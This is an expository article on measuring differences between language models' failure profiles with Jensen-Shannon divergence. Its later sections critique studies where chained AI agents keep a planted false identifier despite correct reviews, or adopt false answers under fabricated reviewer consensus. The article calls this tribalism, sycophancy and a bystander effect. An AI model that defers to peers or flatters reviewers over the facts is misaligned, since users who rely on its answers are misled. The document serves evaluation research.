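# Comparing how language models fail with Jensen-Shannon divergence

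## Failure profiles and how the divergence between them is calculated

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1 bit, for distributions with no outcome in common. Researchers who evaluate large language models use it to compare how two models fail. They sort each model's failed attempts into categories such as "called the wrong tool" or "stopped too early", work out what share of that model's failures falls into each category, and calculate the divergence between the two sets of shares.

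Two models can both score 60% on the same benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and still fail in quite different ways. Researchers disagree about what the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their failure profiles means. Some read it as evidence about the mechanism of failure, meaning the process inside a model or agent system that produces it. Others treat it only as a description of outcomes, and others would compare which tasks each model fails instead of the share of failures of each type. All of them need to know what goes into the divergence, because researchers calculate it in several ways.

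### From failed runs to a profile

A failure profile starts with a fixed list of categories. Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, tested nine models as agents, which means that each model worked through its tasks step by step, reading and changing files in a sandboxed computer. They then put every failed run into one of five categories: wrong output, collateral edit (the agent changed a file it should have left alone), iteration-cap hit (it ran out of steps), malformed loop, or execution error. To get a model's profile, count its failures in each category and divide by its total number of failures. If category i has nᵢ of N failures, its share is

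pᵢ = nᵢ / N

and the shares add up to 1. That is all a probability distribution over categories needs to be.

*EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents on professional engineering software, reports counts as well as shares. Of 3,366 runs that scored zero, 1,658 (49.26%) ended with the agent declaring the task complete, 1,501 (44.59%) reached the turn limit, 167 (4.96%) ended with the agent declaring failure, 37 (1.10%) ran out of time, and 3 (0.09%) ended when the desktop closed or restarted unexpectedly. These counts exclude ten failures whose records pointed to a fault in the evaluator, and they include a run only once if two experiments shared it.

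The rule for assigning labels matters because a run can go wrong in two ways at once but receives only one label. In the *WorldBench* results, EuroLLM-9B, the weakest of the nine models, reached the iteration cap in 58% of its runs and succeeded in only 10.8%. The cap accounts for 43% of its failures, which is about 38% of its runs. Even if every successful run had also reached the cap, roughly one run in eleven reached the cap, failed, and received some other label.

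*UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, avoids the choice by allowing several labels for one failed run, so each category's share is a share of labels. Suppose 100 runs fail, and 40 get two labels while the other 60 get one, for 140 labels in all. A category with 35 labels then has a share of 25%, even though 35% of the failed runs have that label. Counting labels is valid, but a divergence between a profile of labels and a profile of runs would mean very little.

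Both models also need the same list of outcomes, because a different list would give a different profile from the same failures. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a model's answers in general, which is to include every outcome found in either distribution and enter a zero where one of them lacks it. The same procedure works for failures.

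A failure profile can leave out successes or include them as a category, and papers do both. A profile that covers failures only, as in *WorldBench*, records the failure composition. One that includes successes also reflects the failure rate, the share of all attempts that fail. The same two models can therefore be close on one kind of profile and far apart on the other. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, reports each run as a strict pass or one of four kinds of incomplete run: those that used up their 150 actions, those that left only facts and documents to find, those that left only operations and forms to carry out, and those that left some of both. The last kind accounts for 358 runs, which is 34% of the 1,053 incomplete runs but only 18% of all 1,974 runs (14 models, 47 simulated worlds, three runs in each).

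### Kullback-Leibler divergence, and where it breaks

The obvious starting point for comparing two profiles is older than JSD. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their divergence for the statistical problem of discrimination, that is, of telling which of two populations a sample came from. It goes by several names, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "information for discrimination" and "directed divergence" among them. For profiles P and Q over the same categories,

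KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over the categories, and a category with pᵢ = 0 contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits. With natural logarithms it comes out in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats (the natural logarithm of 2).

For a failure of type i, log(pᵢ / qᵢ) measures how strongly the failure suggests that it came from model P rather than model Q. It is positive if P fails that way more often than Q, and negative if Q does so more often. KL(P‖Q) is the average of this value over failures that come from P.

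Take two models that will serve for the rest of the section. Model A's failures are 50% wrong tool calls, 30% early stops and 20% wrong answers. Model B's are 20%, 30% and 50%. Now add a model C, whose failures are half wrong tool calls and half wrong answers, and which never stops early. If failures come from C, they favour C over A by 0.66 bits each on average:

KL(C‖A) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.5) + 0 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.66

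The divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. When the comparison is reversed, the early stops contribute 0.3 log₂(0.3/0), which makes the divergence infinite. This is because a single early stop proves that the failure did not come from C, which is infinitely strong evidence. No failure from C can rule out A in the same way, because A shows every category that C does.

This asymmetry does not need a zero. If one model's failures split 90/10 between two categories and another's split 50/50, the divergence is 0.53 bits from the first to the second and 0.74 bits the other way. (Between A and B the two directions happen to agree, at 0.40 bits, but only because the two profiles are mirror images.)

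Zeros are common in failure profiles. The unexpected desktop closures in *EngiWorld* occurred three times in 3,366 failures, so at most three models can have had one, and the KL divergence is infinite from any model that had one to any model that had none. With a few dozen failures per model, chance alone will produce zeros. Replacing each zero with a tiny share makes the divergence finite, but the result depends heavily on the share chosen. KL(A‖C) is about 2.2 bits if C's share of early stops is set to 0.001, and about 5.2 bits if it is set to 0.000001.

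*AdaSD* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure built on JSD because of the same problem with KL divergence. In its system, a small model drafts text and a large model checks it, rejecting a word when the two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. KL divergence can become infinite when the predictions differ a lot, which makes any threshold on it hard to manage.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

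Jianhua Lin introduced JSD under that name in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (1991). The idea is to stop comparing the two profiles with each other directly, and to compare each with their average. Let M be the distribution with shares mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. This is the profile of an imaginary pool of failures, half of them from each model. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

For models A and B, working in bits:

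| Category | A | B | M | A's term, pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) | B's term, qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool call | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.257 | −0.161 |
| Stopped early | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.161 | +0.257 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

The JSD is the average of the two sums, about 0.096 bits, or 0.066 nats. Early stops add nothing to it, because both models stop early equally often.

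There is an equivalent form in terms of entropy, H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how uncertain one is about the category of the next failure. Write log(pᵢ/mᵢ) as log pᵢ − log mᵢ, do the same for Q, and collect the pieces. The parts with log pᵢ and log qᵢ give −½H(P) − ½H(Q), and the parts with log mᵢ add up to H(M). Hence

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

JSD is the extra uncertainty that comes from pooling the two models' failures. If the models failed in the same proportions, pooling would add no uncertainty. In the example, A and B each have an entropy of 1.485 bits and the pool has 1.581, so the JSD is again 0.096 bits.

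JSD is symmetric, because swapping P and Q leaves M unchanged and only exchanges the two halves of the formula. It is also at most 1 bit. Since mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, it is at least half of pᵢ, so pᵢ/mᵢ is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. KL(P‖M) is an average of these logarithms, so it is at most 1 bit. The same holds for KL(Q‖M), and therefore for JSD, which is the average of the two. JSD is exactly 1 bit only when the models have no category of failure in common, because pᵢ/mᵢ must then equal 2 in every category that occurs in P, which happens only if qᵢ is zero there. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so JSD is zero only when P and Q both equal M, and so equal each other.

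JSD is also always finite. Any category that appears in either model's profile has a positive share in M, so the calculation never divides by zero. For A and C, JSD is 0.198 bits, even though KL(A‖C) has no finite value.

A simpler measure often appears next to JSD. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance between A and B is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.30, which means 30% of A's failures would have to change category to turn its profile into B's. Total variation and JSD in bits both range from 0 to 1, and JSD never exceeds total variation, but the two grow at different rates. *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) derives upper and lower bounds on JSD in terms of the *square* of the variation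 distance. For example, if the gap between A and B shrinks from 30 points to 10, so that the profiles are 40/30/30 and 30/30/40, total variation falls to a third of its earlier value, 0.10, while JSD falls to about a ninth, 0.010 bits.

A JSD that looks negligible can therefore accompany a difference that most people would call substantial. *EngiWorld* provides a real example, though the comparison is between two ways of operating the software, not two models. When agents used a command line, 60.6% of their 655 failures ended with a declaration that the task was complete, and 35.9% ended at the turn limit. When they used a graphical interface, those shares were 37.0% and 55.3% of 851 failures. With the three small categories combined, the total variation distance is 0.24, while the JSD is only about 0.04 bits.

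Counting success as a category can raise or lower the JSD. Suppose two models' failures divide in exactly the same proportions, but one model fails 20% of the time and the other 60%. Their JSD is 0 on a profile of failures only and 0.125 bits when success is included, all of it due to the difference in failure rate. If A and B each fail on 10% of their attempts, their JSD is 0.096 bits over failures but only a tenth of that over all outcomes, because nine attempts in ten are successes, which are equally common in both models and add nothing to the divergence. A paper that compares strong models on profiles including success will tend to find them close, whatever their failures look like.

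### Why some papers take the square root

People who compare a dozen models usually want to map them or sort them into clusters, and a metric helps with both. A metric is a measure of distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical things, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from P to Q through R is never shorter than going directly. JSD has the first two properties but doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

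The square root of JSD satisfies the triangle inequality, but JSD itself does not. For example, if one model fails only through wrong tool calls and another only through early stops, they have no failure types in common, so their JSD is 1 bit. A third model whose failures are split evenly between the two types is 0.311 bits from each. Those two values add up to 0.623 bits, which is less than the 1 bit between the first two models. With square roots, the distance between the first two models is still 1, but the distances through the third add up to 0.558 + 0.558 = 1.116.

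The square root of JSD is called the Jensen-Shannon distance, and it satisfies the triangle inequality for all profiles. The usual citation is Endres and Schindelin (2003), *A new metric for probability distributions*. Their metric is the square root of JSD up to a constant factor, and they describe it as having a natural Bayesian interpretation. The triangle inequality is the only metric property that is hard to prove. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a full proof and calls the central step an elaborate calculus exercise. Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, showed that probability distributions can be placed as points in a Hilbert space (ordinary Euclidean space, allowed to have infinitely many dimensions) so that the straight-line distances between them are exactly these square roots, which is a good reason to draw maps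 of the profiles.

The distance between A and B is the square root of 0.096, or about 0.31, which is close to their total variation distance of 0.30. The two measures tend to be close for moderate differences like these because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so its square root grows roughly in proportion to the gap. A gap of 10 points, for example, gives a distance of about 0.10.

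### Guessing which model failed

JSD can also be read as mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This reading is probably the most useful for deciding whether a value is large. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, in the documentation of the Python information theory package dit, illustrates it with two urns of coloured balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, and JSD is the mutual information between the urn and the ball's colour.

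The JSD measures how much a failure's category reduces, on average, our uncertainty about which model produced it. If we choose model A or model B by a fair coin toss and draw one of its failures at random, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the failure is a wrong tool call, the odds are 5 to 2 for A, and 0.863 bits remain. A wrong answer gives the same odds for B and leaves the same uncertainty. An early stop is equally likely from either model, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit. Wrong tool calls and wrong answers make up 70% of draws, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.863 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.904 bits. The JSD is therefore 1 − 0.904 = 0.096 bits.

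The best strategy for guessing which model produced a failure is to name A for a wrong tool call, B for a wrong answer, and either for an early stop. This is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing blind. The best possible accuracy is always (1 + TV)/2, so it is calculated from total variation, not JSD. In this example, a JSD of 0.096 bits, though small on a scale from 0 to 1, corresponds to 65% accuracy from a single failure.

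The fair coin gives the two models equal weight however many failures each has. If a researcher instead pools 900 failures of A with 100 of B and draws from the pool, guessing "A" is already right 90% of the time, so there is less left to learn about which model the failure came from. Lin's paper also defines JSD for unequal weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the JSD for the same two profiles is 0.035 bits. If a profile is built from labels, as in *UniACE*, each draw picks a label rather than a failure.

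### Bits, nats and distances under one name

The same pair of profiles can produce any of the following numbers:

| Measure | A and B | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| JSD in bits | 0.096 | 1 |
| JSD in nats | 0.066 | 0.693 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.310 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logarithm | 0.258 | 0.833 |
| Total variation distance | 0.300 | 1 |

Papers on language models use all of these conventions, and none is standard. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from the first word of their answers, uses base 2. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), on how sensitive models are to the wording of physics problems, uses nats. Usage already varied in 2016, when *Hilbert Exclusion*, a paper on search algorithms, spelled out its formula because authors used the term "with slightly different meanings".

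Software adds to the confusion between the divergence and its square root, the distance. SciPy's *jensenshannon*, a standard Python function, returns the distance and uses natural logarithms by default. One of its documented examples compares a 100/0 split with a 50/50 split and gives 0.4645, where base 2 would give 0.558. Anyone who ran the function on A and B and read the result as a divergence in bits would report 0.258 instead of 0.096. The function in dit returns the divergence itself. A user of an R package pointed out on GitHub that its Jensen-Shannon "distance" was actually the divergence.

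Even a single paper can use three versions of the measure. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models to state how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports, and compared the resulting distributions. Most of their results are divergences in nats. One comparison, between two ways of eliciting the distribution, is in bits to match an adjacent column of entropies. Their seasonal comparison and a few others are distances. They explain this clearly in an appendix and warn against comparing values across the groups, but a reader who skips the appendix can seriously misread the results.

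Jensen-Shannon figures can be compared directly only if they are in the same units and are all divergences or all distances, which are the square roots of divergences. The divergence between two sizes of the Llama model, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, is 0.47 nats. The divergence between the two ways of eliciting a distribution from the larger model is slightly smaller, at 0.44 nats, but appears larger when given as 0.64 bits. Huang and colleagues report a mean divergence of 0.098 between summer and winter, after squaring the distances. This is less than a third of the 0.33 that the paper gives for changing the traveller's age, but the unsquared seasonal distances would typically be around 0.3, making the two effects look about equal.

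If a paper does not state its logarithm base, readers can only work out a range for the divergence. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the "failure-mode profiles" of small and large models on mathematics problems and reported Jensen-Shannon distances from 0.041 to 0.146, but the appendix that gives these values does not state the base. If the largest value is a square root, as the word "distance" implies, the divergence is 0.021 bits with base 2 or 0.031 bits with natural logarithms. If the software returned a divergence mislabelled as a distance, the divergence is 0.146 bits with base 2 or 0.211 bits with natural logarithms. The pairs in the paper's table rank the same in every case, because squaring and changing units preserve order. But models A and B, at 0.096 bits, could be either much further apart than the most distant pair in that table or a good deal closer.

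## The view that a divergence shows models failing by different mechanisms

Researchers choose failure categories because they want to know why a model fails. "Called the wrong tool" and "stopped too early" suggest different faults, which need different repairs. If most of one model's failures have the first label and most of another's have the second, a natural conclusion is that the two models fail by different processes. On this view, the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different those processes are.

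Some papers make only limited claims of this kind. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) compared small models on problems with a numeric answer. With the most predictable decoding setting, nearly all of OLMoE-7B's failures consisted of extra text around the answer, while every failure of Qwen2.5-3B was a wrong number in the right format. The paper attributes OLMoE's failures to a "behavioral deficit" and Qwen's to a "capability limitation". Wu and colleagues found that the failure profiles of small and large models are much more similar within a model family than across families, and infer that part of the profile is specific to the family.

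Shehata and Li (2026) go much further in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*. They calculate JSD between three leading models, name the mechanism they think it reveals, and derive a safety rule for multi-agent systems. Their paper is the fullest statement of the view, and it reports its results in enough detail for readers to test the view against them.

### Three agents and a planted error

Shehata and Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in chains of three agents. They planted a false identifier in the first agent's answer, so every chain began with an error. The second agent reviewed that answer. The third received the problem, the answer and the review, and gave the chain's final answer. They ran 12 arrangements of the three models on 1,067 tasks, for a total of 12,804 runs. The tasks came from GAIA (multi-step fact-checking questions for general assistants), MultiChallenge (multi-turn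 conversations) and SWE-bench (software problems from GitHub).

A run counted as a failure if the false identifier appeared in the last agent's resolution, unless a filter detected that the agent was rejecting it. A keyword search determined whether the review was correct. For one arrangement on each benchmark, the authors compared this method with a language model judge and report identical accuracy.

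Each run therefore ends in one of three ways. The last agent may keep the error although the review was correct, which the authors call tribalism. It may keep the error after a review that was itself wrong, which they call sycophancy. Or it may drop the error, and the chain succeeds. These are the profiles they give for each model as the last agent:

| Last agent | Error kept despite a correct review | Error kept after a wrong review | Success |
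|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.552 | 0.290 | 0.158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.176 | 0.071 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.329 | 0.120 | 0.551 |

Shehata and Li call these profiles "behavioral fingerprints" and use the JSD between two fingerprints as the "architectural distance" between two models. The distance is 0.2773 bits for Gemini and Claude, 0.1300 for Gemini and GPT-5.4, and 0.0329 for Claude and GPT-5.4.

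Proponents of this view argue that two models could have the same error rate but fail for unrelated reasons. They expect a fingerprint to record the logic of a failure as well as its frequency, because two of its three parts separate failures by what the last agent did with the review. The divergence between two fingerprints would then measure how similarly the models weigh an error against a correction. Because Gemini and Claude are far apart, they conclude that the two models must have "diametrically opposed failure mechanisms, not merely different error rates".

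Their proposed mechanism is an "attention latch". *Beyond the Attention Stability Boundary* (2026), their earlier paper, uses the term for a model that stays locked on instructions from early in a conversation and ignores later ones that contradict them. They argue that the last agent in a chain latches onto an error from its own model family, and that a correction from another family's model cannot dislodge it. The experiments used the companies' public interfaces, which show what the models wrote but not how their attention behaved, so the latch can only be inferred from the outcomes.

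### Splitting the divergence in two

The chain rule from information theory splits JSD into a part that depends only on how often each model fails and a part that depends on how its failures divide among the categories. This makes it possible to check exactly whether the models differ in more than their error rates.

Let the two models fail at rates f and g. Among the first model's failures, let category i have the share aᵢ, and among the second model's let it have the share bᵢ. Then for each failure category

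pᵢ = f aᵢ and qᵢ = g bᵢ

Write r = (f + g)/2 for the average failure rate. In the average profile M, category i has the share

mᵢ = (f aᵢ + g bᵢ)/2 = r cᵢ, where cᵢ = (f aᵢ + g bᵢ)/(f + g)

Here cᵢ is the share of category i in a pool of failures to which each model contributes in proportion to how often it fails. Dividing pᵢ by mᵢ gives (f/r)(aᵢ/cᵢ), and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(pᵢ/mᵢ) = log(f/r) + log(aᵢ/cᵢ)

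Now multiply by pᵢ and add up over the failure categories. Since the aᵢ sum to 1, the result is

f log(f/r) + f KL(a‖c)

Success is the one remaining category, and it contributes (1 − f) log[(1 − f)/(1 − r)]. Together with f log(f/r), this is the KL divergence one would get from a profile with only two entries, failure and success. So KL(P‖M) equals the two-entry divergence plus f KL(a‖c). The same steps for the other model give its own two-entry divergence plus g KL(b‖c). Averaging the two,

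JSD(P, Q) = JSD(failure or success) + ½[f KL(a‖c) + g KL(b‖c)]

The last term is r times the JSD between the two models' failure compositions. This is Lin's weighted JSD, with each model weighted in proportion to its failure rate. The term is zero whenever both models' failures divide in the same proportions.

The guessing game gives the same result when played with whole runs instead of failures. The player first learns whether the run failed and, if it did, then learns how. The formula adds the average information the player gains from each step.

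For Gemini and Claude, f = 0.842 and g = 0.247. Gemini's failures divide 66/34 between errors kept despite a correct review and errors kept after a wrong one, and Claude's divide 71/29. GPT-5.4 fails at a rate of 0.449, and its failures divide 73/27. Applying the formula to the printed profiles gives:

| Pair | JSD in bits | From failure rates | From failure composition | Share from failure rates |
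|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.2773 | 0.2763 | 0.0010 | 99.6% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.4 | 0.1300 | 0.1270 | 0.0030 | 97.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 0.0329 | 0.0328 | 0.0001 | 99.6% |

So nearly all of the divergence that is supposed to show something beyond "different error rates" comes from a difference in error rates. The composition of the failures added 0.001 bits. It would have added 0.42 bits if all of Gemini's failures had been of one kind and all of Claude's of the other, with the failure rates unchanged.

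In the guessing game, a fair coin decides whether the player sees a run from Gemini or Claude. The best strategy is to guess Gemini if the run failed and Claude if it succeeded, which is right about 80% of the time. Knowing the kind of failure doesn't improve this accuracy, because both kinds are more common with Gemini. If the player sees only failures, and each is equally likely to come from either model, the best possible accuracy is about 53%.

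Gemini and Claude could still fail by different mechanisms. One model might fail more often because of a process that the other lacks. But the argument for opposed mechanisms relied on the claim that the fingerprints contain information beyond the error rates, and these fingerprints contain very little.

The composition part of a divergence can be large. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, OLMoE and Qwen share almost no kinds of failure, so the JSD over their failures alone is close to 1 bit. This is a real difference in composition, but "extra text" describes the form of an answer, and the number inside that text may also be wrong.

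### Two numbers for one pair

Shehata and Li give the JSD between Gemini and Claude as 0.5255 in the sentence about opposed mechanisms, but as 0.2773 in the matrix of distances that follows. The second value is the correct JSD in bits for the printed profiles.

The larger value looks like the Jensen-Shannon distance, but the square root of 0.2773 is 0.5266, which is slightly off. A calculation that ignores the failure categories and uses only the two failure rates gives a distance of 0.5256, which is closer.

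The match becomes exact if one recalculates the failure rates in the fingerprints from the full table of results, which lists every arrangement on every benchmark. Each model came last in four arrangements, and averaging those four over the three benchmarks gives failure rates of 0.808 for Gemini and 0.376 for Claude, whereas the fingerprints have 0.842 and 0.247. One can reproduce all three printed failure rates to the third decimal by counting chains of two Geminis followed by a Claude as Gemini's, and chains of two GPTs followed by a Gemini as GPT-5.4's. With the unrounded failure rates from this grouping, the distance between Gemini and Claude is 0.5255.

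This reconstruction doesn't match all of the paper's figures. It gives Gemini 0.610 and 0.232 for the two kinds of failure, while the paper reports 0.552 and 0.290. Still, the figure offered as proof of more than "different error rates" was most likely a distance between two error rates.

The grouping makes Claude look much more reliable than it was, because it counts the runs where Claude came after two Geminis as Gemini's. Claude kept the error in 86.7% of those runs on GAIA, 88.3% on MultiChallenge and 54.2% on SWE-bench. In its other three arrangements, its failure rate never exceeded 40%.

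When the runs are grouped by the model that actually came last, the profiles are 0.613, 0.196 and 0.192 for Gemini (which sum to 1.001 because of rounding) and 0.242, 0.134 and 0.624 for Claude. The JSD falls from 0.277 to 0.151 bits, and failure rates still account for about 96% of it. The small difference in the composition of failures also reverses. Errors kept after a wrong review make up 34% of Gemini's failures and 29% of Claude's in the printed fingerprints, but 24% of Gemini's and 36% of Claude's in the regrouped profiles.

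Claude's results also vary a great deal with which models it is placed behind. Averaged over the three benchmarks, its profile behind two other Claudes differs from its profile behind two Geminis by 0.274 bits, almost exactly the printed divergence of 0.277 bits between Gemini and Claude. About 0.04 bits of that 0.274 is composition, some forty times as much as the printed profiles show between the two models. Since a single model's profiles can differ by this much, a divergence of 0.277 bits is not enough to establish that Gemini and Claude fail by opposed mechanisms.

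The paper also treats a small divergence as a sign that two models are related. It counts models as architecturally unrelated when their divergence is above 0.10, and its example of a pair near zero is Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Everywhere else in the paper, related models are those in the same model family, and under the safety rule it derives, designers should take the last agent from a different family than the agent that made the error. Claude and GPT-5.4 are unrelated by that definition, and their divergence is small simply because their failure rates are closer to each other than either is to Gemini's.

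### How the reviewer shapes the labels

Whether a failure counts as tribalism or sycophancy depends on both what the last agent did and whether the review it received happened to be correct, and the fingerprints don't separate these two factors.

Shehata and Li define tribalism as the probability that the last agent keeps the error given that the review was correct, and sycophancy as the same probability given that the review was wrong. But the figures they report are shares of all runs, not conditional probabilities. When three Geminis worked on GAIA, tribalism was 60.1%, sycophancy 33.9% and the total failure rate 94.0%, which is the sum of the two. The same holds, within rounding, throughout the results, and probabilities with different conditions would not generally add up this way. Because the figures are shares of all runs, each can be no larger than the share of runs in which the reviewer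 gave that kind of review.

The effect is easy to see if the reviewer changes and the last agent stays the same. On GAIA, a Gemini reviewer was right in 66.1% of runs and a Claude reviewer in 99.0%. With a Gemini in both the first and the last position, the two reviewers lead to these figures:

| Reviewer | Tribalism | Sycophancy | Error kept when the review was correct | Error kept when the review was wrong |
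|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 60.1% | 33.9% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude | 90.7% | 1.0% | 92% | 100% |

The last two columns are each share divided by the share of runs that had that kind of review. Gemini behaved the same way in both chains, keeping the error almost regardless of what the reviewer wrote. The reviewer accounts for the whole difference between the failures, which split 64/36 in one chain and 99/1 in the other, a JSD of 0.18 bits.

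Conditional rates are a better guide to what the last agent does. For chains of three identical agents, which the authors use as their baseline, they are as follows:

| Three agents of | GAIA, correct review | GAIA, wrong review | MultiChallenge, correct | MultiChallenge, wrong | SWE-bench, correct | SWE-bench, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 98% |
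| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 95% | 27% | 95% | 77% | 91% |

Each cell shows the share of such cases in which the last agent kept the error. Some of these shares are based on few runs. For example, GPT-5.4 received only about 21 wrong reviews on MultiChallenge.

The gap between Gemini and Claude is real and very large, but Gemini keeps the error more often than Claude in every column, whether the review is right or wrong. If the models failed by opposed mechanisms, each ought to do worse where the other does better. For example, one might ignore good corrections while the other accepts bad ones.

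The table does show something like that, but between Claude and GPT-5.4. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 mostly did what the reviewer recommended. It dropped the error after most correct reviews and kept it after nearly all wrong ones. Claude usually dropped the error whether the review was correct or wrong. It kept the error more often than GPT-5.4 after correct reviews and much less often after wrong ones. Their failure rates were nearly equal, at 24.3% for Claude and 22.9% for GPT-5.4, but Claude's failures divided about 95/5 and GPT-5.4's about 46/54. The JSD between the two chains is 0.054 bits, and nearly all of it comes from composition.

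Shehata and Li were looking for this kind of contrast, but their method hides it. Claude and GPT-5.4 have the smallest distance in the matrix, and Shehata and Li offer them as an example of kinship. Averaging over arrangements and benchmarks obscured the difference in composition, and the failure rates obscured it further. The contrast is better evidence about mechanism than the 0.2773 bits between Gemini and Claude, but it doesn't settle the question either, because each model reviewed its own chain and the reviews may have differed in more than correctness.

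### Where the latch factor comes from

The same confusion between shares and conditional probabilities produces the paper's main evidence for the attention latch. Let B be the chance that the reviewer is right, t the chance that the last agent keeps the error after a correct review, and s the chance that it does so after a wrong one. The total failure rate must then be

t B + s (1 − B)

Shehata and Li use this formula to predict how often a chain will fail. They then divide the observed failure rate by the predicted rate and call the ratio the attention latch factor. For a chain of three Gemini models on MultiChallenge, the predicted rate is 50% and the observed rate is 100%, so the factor is 2. They take this to mean that kinship between agents doubles the chance of failure.

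With true conditional probabilities, the formula is an identity, so the ratio is always 1. Gemini kept the error after every correct review and every wrong one, so t and s are both 1 and the predicted failure rate is 100%. The paper's prediction is too low because its inputs are shares of all runs. Those shares already include the reviewer's accuracy, and the calculation then multiplies by that accuracy again.

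As a result, the factor mostly depends on how often the reviewer is right. If the reviewer is right half the time, the formula multiplies both shares by one half, and the factor is exactly 2 for any model at any failure rate. If the reviewer is always right, the factor is 1. The results fit this closely. On MultiChallenge, a chain of Claude, Gemini and Claude failed in 28.2% of runs, but its reviewer was right 52.3% of the time and its latch factor is 2.01. A chain of Gemini, Claude and Gemini failed in 99.6% of runs with a reviewer that was right 99.2% of the time, and its factor is 1.02. The formula gives a factor of about 2 whenever a reviewer is right about half the time, though the authors interpret the repeated appearance of 2 across different models as the sign of a universal limit.

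The paper also uses JSD to explain the factor, but gives conflicting accounts. In one passage, it concludes that the factor approaches 2 as the distance between models approaches zero. In another, it reports values between 1.1 and 1.5 for close pairs on easier tasks, and the maximum of 2 for pairs beyond the 0.10 threshold.

### Swapping the last agent

The strongest evidence in the April paper comes from failure rates, not a divergence. On GAIA, Shehata and Li compared two chains that both began with a Gemini error and a Claude review. The reviewer was correct about 99% of the time in one chain and 98% in the other. The chain failed in 91.7% of runs when Gemini was the last agent and in 23.9% when Claude was. The difference was larger on MultiChallenge (99.6% against 8.6%) and smaller on SWE-bench (73.0% against 25.0%).

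Only the last agent changed, so this is good evidence that the choice of last agent matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence for loyalty to one's own family, because the swap also changes how the last agent is related to the others. Gemini shares a family with the agent that made the error, while Claude shares one with the reviewer. A chain with a GPT error, a Claude review and a final Gemini would help separate the two explanations, but it isn't among the 12 arrangements.

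The closest substitute is a setup with two GPTs followed by a Gemini. After a correct review, the final Gemini kept the GPT's error in 42% of cases on GAIA and 61% on MultiChallenge. When the error came from a Gemini and the review from a Claude, it kept the error in 92% and nearly 100% of cases. These differences give the kinship account some support, although the reviewer changed along with the source of the error. The SWE-bench results don't support it, since the final Gemini kept 74% of the GPT errors and 73% of the Gemini errors.

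### The authors' later evidence

Shehata and Li have since published two further studies of how models give way to their peers. Both use better evidence about process instead of relying on a divergence between failure profiles.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested the same three models in 22,500 runs. Each model had to trace an identifier through a series of log entries, with a false identifier placed at the start of the prompt. Shehata and Li told the model that a number of named reviewers would check its work. When there were two or more, they added that the reviewers had already agreed on the false answer. The reviewers were fictional, so every model faced the same kind of pressure. A judge from a different model family read both the reasoning and the answer and recorded whether the model adopted, rejected or ignored the false answer.

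The controls are much stronger than in the April study. When the false identifier was present but there were no reviewers, the models adopted it in at most 2% of runs. When two reviewers agreed, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the SWE-bench version of the task fell from 100% to 23%, and it adopted the false answer in 74% of runs. Gemini's accuracy stayed at or above 59% on all three versions. Claude almost never adopted the false answer.

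These results undercut the idea of a fixed fingerprint. In the April paper, Gemini was the model that persisted in errors and GPT-5.4 was in between, but in the bystander study GPT-5.4 yielded most. The effect of kinship also changed sign between benchmarks. With five reviewers on SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 scored 29% when all were GPTs and 47% when all were Claudes. On GAIA, it scored 62% with GPTs and 43% with Claudes. The April paper had called tribalism an invariant property of how agents interact, but Shehata and Li now give kinship a separate value for each model and each kind of task.

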